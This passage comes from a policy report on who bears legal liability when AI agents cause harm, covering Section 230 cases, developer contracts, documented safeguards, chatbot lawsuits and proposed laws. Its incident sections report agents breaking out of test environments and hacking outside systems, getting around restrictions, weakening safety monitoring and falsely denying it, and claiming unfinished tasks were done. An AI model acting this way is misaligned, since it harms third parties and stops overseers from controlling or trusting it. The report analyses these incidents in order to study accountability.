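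### From what people posted to what companies designed

Since about 2021, lawyers suing platforms have increasingly avoided Section 230 by challenging a product's design instead of a user's post. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat, a messaging app, had a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car ran off the road at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this.

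In May 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the parents sue Snap, reasoning that they were accusing it of making a dangerous product and that their claim would be the same if nobody had ever sent the photo. Snap removed the filter the following month, saying that people hardly used it any more. That may be true, but Snap had kept the filter through years of criticism while courts were dismissing such claims. This is one of the few cases in which a change in immunity and a change in a particular safety feature came so close together.

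*Anderson v. TikTok* went further, because it concerned videos users had made. TikTok's algorithm showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of people choking themselves until they passed out, and she died trying it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation. The court considered TikTok's selection of videos the company's own expression. Two other appeals courts had held in 2019 that Section 230 covers automated recommendations, including Facebook's suggestions of material from the militant group Hamas.

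The disagreement continued in August 2026, when a New Mexico court decided that Section 230 does not protect Meta's product design and algorithms, according to Crowell & Moring's follow-up. Meta is also using Section 230 to challenge a Los Angeles verdict against it and Google over a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves.

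Platforms can win in court even without immunity. Survivors of a racist shooting in Buffalo and relatives of those killed alleged that addictive platforms had helped to radicalise the gunman. In November 2026 New York's highest court dismissed their claims by 4–3 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority didn't rely on Section 230. It found the link between their designs and the killings too weak, because the gunman's own decision came between them (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The judge who cast the deciding vote was open to claims from people harmed directly by a platform's design.

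The guesthouse would have a simpler argument on causation. The only person who acts between the developer's design choice and the flood of requests is a traveller who asked for a hotel and never decided to attack the guesthouse's website.

### Could immunity cover an AI agent?

A developer might argue that an agent only does what its user asks, much as a website only hosts what its users post. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued similarly about chatbots. She said users should be held responsible for the output because it depends entirely on their instructions, but conceded that it would be hard to persuade a court.

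The statute's wording counts against her view. It protects a service only from liability for information that another party provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a provider. A company that generates a sentence is at least partly responsible for it. Reason magazine reports that Cox, who helped write the law, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that it would not protect ChatGPT's own content. When Fortune (2025) looked at the question, Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 in a suit over its chatbot.

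A federal judge in California came close to deciding the point in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who lost money in a stock scam said the fraudsters had used Meta's AI tool to write and illustrate their Facebook advertisements. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the text without the fraudsters' prompts, but said the language "is still the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because the victims there complained only that Meta's algorithm spread advertisements the fraudsters had written.

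Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge in *Bouck* assumed the allegations were true and that other courts don't have to follow him. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, describes how Meta's authorship allowed the victims to overcome Section 230 but ultimately caused them to lose the case in June, because a federal law bars many state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy shares.

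A court in Munich reached a similar view of authorship in the 2026 case over Google's search summaries. Techdirt reports that the summaries had wrongly connected two publishers to scams, although none of the linked sources did. If the law gave Google immunity for such a summary, the publishers would have no human author to sue instead. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects to immunity for AI on this ground, saying it would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person".

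All these disputes were about words and pictures. Booking a room is an act, so it is even further from what Section 230 covers. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in 2019, when HomeAway and Airbnb challenged a Santa Monica rule against taking bookings for unregistered homes. The court held that the city could enforce the rule because it concerned the companies' own transactions and did not require them to check what hosts wrote in their listings. A developer whose agent pays for a room in Florida looks more like a company processing a booking than one displaying a listing.

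A 2025 case about truck software also helps to distinguish acts from posts. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes the defendant, EZ Lynk, as running a kind of app store. The US government alleged that drivers used EZ Lynk's system, with software written by other people, to turn off their vehicles' emissions controls. The Second Circuit allowed the suit to continue because the government also alleged that EZ Lynk had helped to develop that software. Developers of AI agents normally do much more than that to shape what their products do.

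Section 230 therefore doesn't seem to bar the guesthouse's claim. The guesthouse would be complaining that a program sent too many requests, which wouldn't require treating the developer as the publisher of anything. Section 230 doesn't seem to bar the traveller's claim either, because the hotel's listing gave the correct address and the agent made the mistake.

A developer is more likely to have immunity when the false information comes from somebody else. Suppose a fraudster advertises a hotel that doesn't exist, and an agent shows the listing to a traveller, who decides to pay. If the traveller sues the developer only for displaying the listing, Section 230 may well apply. If the agent recommended the hotel in its own words or paid for it unasked, the claim concerns what the developer's product did. A developer could also try this defence after a prompt injection, because the hidden instructions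 came from a third party. But the victim would probably sue over the agent's failure to resist those instructions, and after *Lemmon* that looks like a claim about the product's design. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent is defective if it lacks guardrails or doesn't ask for human approval before high-stakes actions.

Companies may have to choose between keeping some immunity and building better safeguards. Crowell & Moring advise platforms to avoid prompts and defaults that steer AI output according to its content. A standing instruction to check ambiguous city names does this. The judge in *Bouck* also used Meta's screening against it, because Meta's software had reviewed the advertisements and the judge thought even a cursory look would have raised suspicion. Goldman calls this treatment of automated review superficial. The judge's reasoning comes close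 to repeating the Prodigy ruling, in which trying to catch harmful material left the company worse off.

The clause protecting good-faith removal addresses that problem without excusing failures to act. It might already cover an agent that refuses to open a page it classes as violent or obscene, though probably not one that stops to ask the user about a hotel. The clause makes safeguards less expensive by protecting a company from lawsuits over them. Cox and Wyden put it in the same section as protection from lawsuits over the harm itself, which gives a company less need for safeguards.

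Congress could still rewrite the section, and a Senate draft from March 2026 would repeal it after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Even without immunity, developers can try to place responsibility on users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that in July 2026 the AI company xAI sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual abuse images of children. At the time, xAI was itself a defendant in suits that blamed it for Grok's output.

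## What AI developers have done under current law

xAI's lawsuit is unusual because developers rarely need a court to make their users responsible. Users usually accept that responsibility when they sign up. The large AI companies' contracts put most losses on customers, yet the same companies have built many safeguards.

### Terms for consumers

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what dots, the personal agents it launched in September 2026, do on their behalf, including purchases. The terms also require users to set limits, review their dot's actions and watch their accounts. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of changes to companies' terms, dates the clause to 30 September, so OpenAI probably introduced it with the product rather than after a dispute over it.

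If a dot buys the wrong thing, OpenAI expects the user to report the error promptly to the bank or payment provider. That won't help the traveller much, because the bank will probably treat the Florida booking as authorised.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does for them in other systems. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is sensible for a draft email, but harder to do for a non-refundable booking if the agent pays before the user sees it.

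OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit what a consumer can recover to $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is more. Anthropic's limit is the greater of $100 and six months' fees. A traveller who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic towards the $600 room. The traveller would first have to win the claim against a company that provides its service "as is".

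These limits greatly reduce what a developer would save by building the safeguard in the earlier example, which costs $50 and removes a 1.5% chance of a $10,000 loss. On average, the safeguard saves a developer $150 per user if the developer owes the full loss, but only $3.60 if it owes at most $240, and $1.80 if it owes at most $120. If compensation to customers were the only reason to build safeguards, neither company would build this one.

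Both companies acknowledge that some places don't allow such limits. OpenAI's consumers also agree to settle most disputes through private arbitration and not to join class actions, though they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. A $600 claim can still go to a small-claims court. But if an agent made the same $600 mistake for 10,000 travellers, they couldn't combine their losses into one $6 million lawsuit, and most would probably never bother to claim.

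Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents' duties to consumers, compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It found that all four companies implicitly leave risk with users, through "as is" clauses and similar language, and that paying for a subscription makes no material difference. It also found that OpenAI expressly denies an agency relationship in its separate business agreement. Such a clause would make it harder for a customer to argue, as Stern and Greenwood suggest, that the company owed the customer an agent's duty of loyalty.

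The two largest agent developers differ on whether consumers must pay when an outsider brings a claim against the developer. Anthropic's consumers agree to cover its losses from any claim related to their use of Claude or Claude's actions, while OpenAI asks this only of businesses. If a consumer's agent brought down the guesthouse's website and the guesthouse sued Anthropic, Anthropic could in principle recover its losses from the consumer.

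In practice, a consumer with $2,000 can't pay a $10,000 judgment, and a court might refuse to enforce the clause, so Anthropic would still bear most of the loss. A user's lack of money weakens incentives when only the user is liable, but here it would help preserve the developer's incentive to build safeguards.

### Terms for businesses

Google assigns responsibility to business customers more bluntly than the other companies do. Its terms for *Gemini Enterprise*, a workplace AI product, make customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for everything the agents do. The *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service*, which cover a customer service product, replace the duty to configure the agents with a duty to decide whether they suit the customer's purpose, but still make the customer responsible for every action the agents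 take.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and a May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement are more balanced, at least on paper, because each side makes promises to the other.

| Terms | Most the developer owes the customer | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None |
| Anthropic, consumers | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Any related to the customer's use |
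| OpenAI, businesses (2025 version) | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Those related to the customer's own application or content, or to a breach of the agreement |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Those related to the customer's inputs, or to breaches of certain policies |

Anthropic asks more of consumers than of companies, which is odd because companies have lawyers. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since almost anything an agent does is related to some input. OpenAI's business clause is the more important one for start-ups that build agents on its models. If a start-up's agent harms the guesthouse, the claim concerns the start-up's own application, and the start-up has to cover OpenAI.

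In return, both developers promise to cover business customers against claims that their models infringed someone's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's current service terms, customers lose this protection if they disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant safety feature, which gives them a good reason to leave safeguards on. OpenAI could similarly cover mistaken purchases by agents, as long as the customer kept the confirmation screen. It may not have done so because it considers those losses too hard to predict, or because too few customers have demanded it.

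A limit based on fees gives large customers more protection than small ones. A travel company that spends $2 million a year on Anthropic's models could recover up to $2 million, while a small agency that spends $3,000 could recover up to $3,000, even if the same fault caused both losses. Neither could recover lost profits. Anthropic and OpenAI accept even less liability for test versions of their services, whose faults they know least about. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit for test versions to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes liability for them altogether.

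These contracts don't bind the guesthouse, which never signed one. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which warns that agreements between businesses and their suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent.

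### The safeguards that developers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Only four agents had their own system card (a published safety report): OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Nine of the agents had published scores for how well they could do their jobs.

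Some developers may have safeguards they don't describe. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried demonstrations, but didn't run safety tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents. Legal advice may explain some of the silence. OpenAI published its 2025 agent's 91% score for asking first, and future plaintiffs could cite the other 9% against it. Liability could therefore make developers publish less about safety even if it made them do more to improve it.

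Agents from companies under the same American law differ a great deal. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before checkout. According to the researchers, Perplexity's Comet carries on without approval once it has a task, and users can't easily interrupt it. Users were responsible for purchases in both cases, so that rule alone can't explain this difference.

The worry that user liability weakens developers' incentives best fits products that businesses use to build their own agents. Seven of the 13 such products in the index offered optional guardrails but documented no sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. Suppliers of these products often make the customer responsible by contract and also leave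 the safeguards to the customer.

A practical reason for this arrangement, according to Staufer and colleagues, is that the platform can't anticipate every use. A company selling a toolkit would leave some of these choices to customers under any liability rule. But Staufer and colleagues also note that customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, so they choose safeguards without knowing some of the risks.

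Outsiders get less protection than users. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, a feature users want. They published stable identifying details for only seven, although the guesthouse would need such details to recognise an agent and slow it down. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and Browser Use's maker advertised that agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems.

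This is roughly what economic models predict for harm to people who aren't customers. Users gain little when their agents identify themselves to websites, and may be worse off, since Amazon blocks some of the agents it recognises. But ChatGPT Agent's developer went further, making it the only product in the index that signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

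The index also raises doubts about how well users can supervise agents. For 12 of the 30 agents, developers offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Even a detailed report from an agent may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers, then had 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client to protect a secret. It didn't properly check that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

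Shapira and colleagues gave the agents very broad permissions and were looking for failures, so their results don't indicate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. Still, a user who reviews only the agent's own account of its work could do everything OpenAI's clause requires and miss the problem. The agents also refused some harmful requests, such as helping to fake the sender of an email. Users of this open-source software can change an agent's instructions and permissions, but they rely on the model's developer to do much of the training that makes it refuse such requests.

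### Refusals before the lawsuits

Developers were training models to refuse harmful requests well before injured users began suing them. In April 2022, Anthropic published research on training a harmless assistant. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to an AI chatbot came in October 2024.

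Developers didn't wait for a court to hold them responsible, but they may have feared lawsuits before anyone filed one, so this order of events doesn't rule out liability as a cause. But most of the early refusals concerned crime, weapons and abuse, which attract publicity and regulators. They are weak evidence that a developer would spend money on preventing ordinary mistakes, for example by teaching an agent to ask which Naples a traveller means.

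Business customers are another likely cause, because their requests affect what developers build. Twenty-five of the 30 agents in the index had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects data, but only half came from developers that referred to an AI safety framework. Corporate buyers routinely ask for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract, and fewer know what to ask about an agent's behaviour.

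Some safeguards go against customers' wishes. For models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", it can keep and review business customers' data for safety, even if it had agreed not to retain that data. Some of those customers chose that arrangement for confidentiality and presumably dislike the exception. Anthropic owes them little if something goes wrong, so liability to them probably doesn't explain the reviews. It is more likely worried that customers will use powerful models to harm other people, and about how governments would respond.

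Developers also face pressure from their staff to take safety seriously. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and both companies compete for researchers who care about it. This pressure probably encourages research on dangerous capabilities more than it encourages refunds for everyday mistakes, such as an agent booking the wrong hotel room.

Insurers could eventually press developers as well, by charging more for agents with poor safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that insurers mostly don't do this yet. Most of the risk from agents falls under what the industry calls "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, and insurers can't reward customers for reducing a risk they haven't noticed.

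Almost half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI losses from their policies, which leaves the business that uses the agent to pay for them.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents directly and set prices based on their safeguards, because past losses are a poor guide to products that change every few months. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in this plan, but it is close to what Shavell's model would require. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers exclude risks they can't yet handle, such as failures at the companies that supply models, because three of those companies account for over 80% of deployments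 and one fault could cause losses everywhere at once. This could hurt deployers in the meantime. A travel site, for example, would have no insurance for a faulty model, and its contract would limit what it could recover from the model's developer.

### Lawsuits over deaths of teenagers

The best-documented changes developers have made after lawsuits concern chatbots rather than agents that buy things. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. He had spent months talking to its chatbots, which imitate fictional characters. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT.

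| Date | In court | What the company did | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces a pop-up with a crisis line and changes for minors | News coverage of the death |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue it | It announces a separate model for teenagers | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | A judge lets Garcia's product claims go ahead | | |
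| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it plans parental controls | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI launches the controls | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from both companies and five others |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors |
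| November 2025 | OpenAI answers the Raines' claims | Character.AI's limit takes effect | |
| January 2026 | Character Technologies and Google agree to settle with Garcia | | |

In the May 2025 ruling, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia alleged, for example, that the app failed to check users' ages. Under the ruling, a developer could therefore be held liable for leaving out a safeguard. Conway also let claims continue against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying technology and support. The case settled before a jury decided whether the design was defective.

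Character.AI made its strictest change five months after this ruling and one day after the senators announced their bill. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the change. It would have been unlikely to mention the lawsuit even if the lawsuit had influenced its decision, because Garcia's lawyers could have presented that as an admission.

OpenAI announced plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued. Such controls take more than a day to design, so some of the work was probably already under way, and the lawsuit may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to build them. Meta, which wasn't a defendant in either case, also promised new limits on teenagers' use of its chatbots in the same months, after reporters obtained its internal guidelines. It may have been responding to the publicity or trying to avoid being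 sued as its competitors had been.

As with medical devices, a lawsuit and a safeguard can have the same cause. A company might fix a fault that a death exposed even if it knew it would win in court. To separate the lawsuit's effect from the death's, a researcher would need similar deaths after which nobody could sue, and there have been too few deaths for that comparison.

The Raines also allege that in the year before Adam died, OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm so that ChatGPT would keep talking instead of ending the conversation. If so, OpenAI weakened a safeguard when no court had held it liable. Competition for users could explain the decision just as well as low liability. Both may have contributed, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has less to gain from keeping people talking.

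OpenAI's answer in November 2025 comes closer than anything else in these cases to an argument about user responsibility. OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed it partly on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. The company noted that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and barred users from getting around its safety measures. Its current terms contain both rules. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

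A court that accepted this defence would let a developer use its terms against a claim for a death, for which the $100 limit looks far too low. The defence also depends on what OpenAI could reasonably expect. If a company knows that teenagers use its product and that some of them will say a question is for a story, it can foresee that some will break the rule. OpenAI launched parental controls two months before it blamed the user in court, so a developer can improve its safeguards and still argue that it owes nothing for having lacked them.

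By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harm, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts that considered AI socially useful were unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Plaintiffs would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better controls, as they have in computer security.

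### When the developer was the user

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. The developers were running the agents themselves, without a task from any customer, so none of the clauses about users' responsibility could apply.

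In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

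Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

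Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This seriously limits its testing, since much of what a developer wants to test is how an agent behaves on the real web. OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and published the case reports. On 20 October it described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so.

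Neither company was responding to a court judgment. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, so the company's lawyers were probably considering legal risk. But Anthropic also had customers, governments and its own staff to reassure, and any of these might have been reason enough to act.

These incidents are evidence against the view that holding the developer responsible would solve the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had full control of their agents and nobody else to blame, and the agents still broke into other people's systems. But the companies may not have expected to pay much, since the federal hacking statute requires intent and the victims' losses were mostly small. Developers also remove some safeguards in tests to find out what a model can do, so the failures don't show how the models would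 behave in a finished product.

The incidents are an even bigger problem for contracts that rely on users to supervise agents. Some of these actions went unnoticed for weeks or months, although developers have complete logs, monitoring software and specialists. A traveller using an agent on a phone is unlikely to notice such actions sooner.

In a smaller case in Australia, the agent was acting for a user. Axios reports that a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and asked his agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another person's place away. Under terms like OpenAI's, he would be responsible for what the agent did on his behalf, although he had asked only for a place. His agent and the ones that escaped from tests may have had the same fault, a tendency to get past obstacles instead of stopping. The developer, not the user,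 can train that tendency out of the model.

### What this record can and cannot show

Developers have built some safeguards even where users bear the losses. OpenAI's terms leave nearly all of the traveller's loss with the traveller, yet its agent asks before it pays. It is unclear how much more OpenAI would do if it had to refund the $600, because no developer has sold the same agent under both rules. Anthropic comes close to doing this by selling Claude to consumers and businesses on different terms, but both groups use models with largely the same training.

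The most useful evidence would be companies' internal records of when and why they added or dropped a safeguard, which would be more informative than any series of public announcements. Courts can order companies to hand over such records, and Garcia's case might have made some public if it had gone to trial. Settlements tend to keep them private, which is another reason outsiders know so little about how liability affects the design of AI systems.

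## Laws and bills that would reassign responsibility for agents

Lawmakers have proposed new rules without waiting for companies' internal records. Some proposals would make developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause, while others would protect developers from lawsuits or regulate agents without specifying who pays for losses. In early December 2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found important gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop models.

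The table compares ten rules. Only the European directive and California's AB 316 are law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wrote two model bills for legislators to adopt, which it summarises in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) and *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The others are bills, drafts or recommendations in Washington. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

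| Rule | Who pays | Fault standard | Harms covered | Can a contract shift the loss? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including a software developer | None, but the product must be defective | Injury, private property, private data | Not against the injured person | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or sometimes the deployer or user | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Injury, property, money, reputation, distress | No waivers or unreasonable limits | Senate bill, September 2025 |
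| Model product liability bill | The frontier developer, sometimes with others | Existing state product liability law | As under state law | Not from the frontier developer to other businesses | Model text, July 2026 |
| Model catastrophic harm bill | Frontier developers | Strict liability | Mass casualties, disrupted infrastructure, $1 billion of property damage | No | Model text, July 2026 |
| RISE Act | The professional who used the AI, or the client | Conditional immunity for the developer | Errors in professional work | The developer wouldn't need to | Senate bill, June 2025 |
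| White House framework | The person who misused the model | Protection from state penalties | Unlawful acts by third parties | Not addressed | Recommendations, March 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Existing law, minus one defence | Any | Not addressed | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer and the operator | Recklessness or a lack of reasonable limits (reports differ) | Hacking | Unclear | Senate bill, announced October 2026 |
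| CLAIM Act | The developer | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm from AI, including to third parties | Unclear | House draft, October 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act | The agent's provider, in penalties | Loyalty and ordinary prudence | Breaches of duties to users | Duties can't be waived | Senate bill, July 2026, in committee |

### The European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product even if it runs on the developer's own servers, so it covers most AI agents. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Developers can't exclude this liability in their terms of service.

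The directive would do little for either the traveller or the guesthouse. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The traveller lost $600 but suffered none of these harms, and the guesthouse is a business that lost bookings. Both would still have to rely on national contract and negligence law.

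The directive suits cases where an agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying a folder. It gives the developer a reason to make the agent ask before deleting files, keep backups and offer an undo button, but adds almost no reason to make it ask which Naples a traveller means.

The directive also gives developers a reason to keep improving products after selling them. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They can't use this defense if the defect comes from software they still controlled, or from a missing safety update they could have supplied. For example, a developer that discovers in March that its agent deletes folders can't defend itself by arguing that the version it released in January didn't have the defect.

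Developers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it for some products. This defence weakens the incentive to do safety research, which Shavell identified as one advantage of strict liability, because a developer has less to gain from looking for faults that nobody yet knows how to find.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring negligence claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also sometimes have presumed a causal link between a company's breach of a duty of care and the system's harmful output. For AI that wasn't high-risk, which probably includes a booking agent, that presumption would have applied only where the link was excessively difficult to prove.

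The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most for losses the product directive doesn't cover. The guesthouse can't use that directive's rules on evidence, although the owner of the deleted photographs still can.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a broader bill that would classify every AI system as a product. American courts have generally treated standalone software as a service outside product liability, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the classification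 would also close off possible arguments for immunity under Section 230.

A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care over a product's design or warnings, or if the product didn't match an express promise. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken all possible care.

Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial losses, so it would cover the traveller's $600. The strict liability rule probably wouldn't help, because booking the wrong hotel hardly makes an agent "unreasonably dangerous". Negligent design is a better claim. The traveller would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent that compared the hotel's location with the flight to Rome, could have reduced the risk.

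The bill's treatment of contracts may matter more than its definition of fault. Under Section 201, a contract term would be unenforceable if it waives a right, excludes a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability". OpenAI's arbitration clause and its ban on class actions would probably be unenforceable. Its cap on damages might be too, depending on what courts consider reasonable. Without the cap, building the safeguard in the earlier example would save OpenAI much more in expected compensation.

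The ban doesn't mention indemnity clauses, so it's unclear whether it covers them. Anthropic's consumer terms leave Anthropic fully liable to the guesthouse but let it recover its losses from the customer. A court might consider this an unreasonable limit on liability, since Anthropic would no longer bear the loss.

The bill would protect most users from claims by outsiders. Its definition of a "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, which covers the traveller. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it. But if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the court may hold the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed.

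This is close to the reverse of Hay and Spier's residual liability, because the developer pays first and the user may have to pay if the developer can't. A travel company would have good reason to check its supplier's finances and insurance. A consumer is much less likely to check, and could owe the guesthouse $10,000 because a failed start-up left out a safeguard.

Another provision should encourage deployers to add safeguards. A change that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk isn't a substantial modification, so a travel site could add a spending limit without becoming liable as a developer. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity gives no such reassurance to companies that worry about having too much control over an agent.

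According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This could compensate people who have already been injured, but it can't improve the design of the products that injured them.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

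The institute's product liability bill covers only frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose systems that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if left uncontrolled. It would treat these models as products under existing state law and their developers as the manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider how well people could control it, the developer's safety and security measures, and how the model was tested before release.

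These factors would help developers predict which safeguards a court will expect. They might also encourage developers to choose safeguards that are easy to document over ones that work. A developer could show a court its emergency stop button and a long testing report even if the agent still confused one city with another.

The bill would also void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. This would affect the clause in OpenAI's business terms under which a start-up covers claims about its own application. Tsoy's finding that such transfers don't change safety spending probably doesn't apply to start-ups that accept standard terms, so leaving the loss with the developer could well affect how it trains the model.

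The institute's other bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, from one event or over any 12 months. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The Future of Life Institute compares the bill to the law on explosives and toxic chemicals, which can cause great harm even when a company is careful.

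The threshold makes the incentive very uneven. Suppose a faulty update damages guesthouses' computers, at $10,000 each. The bill would add nothing to what the developer owes if the update damaged 90,000 computers in a year, but the developer would owe $1 billion if it damaged 100,000. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to keep a fault from spreading that widely, for example by releasing updates to a few users first, but no new reason to prevent a single wrong booking.

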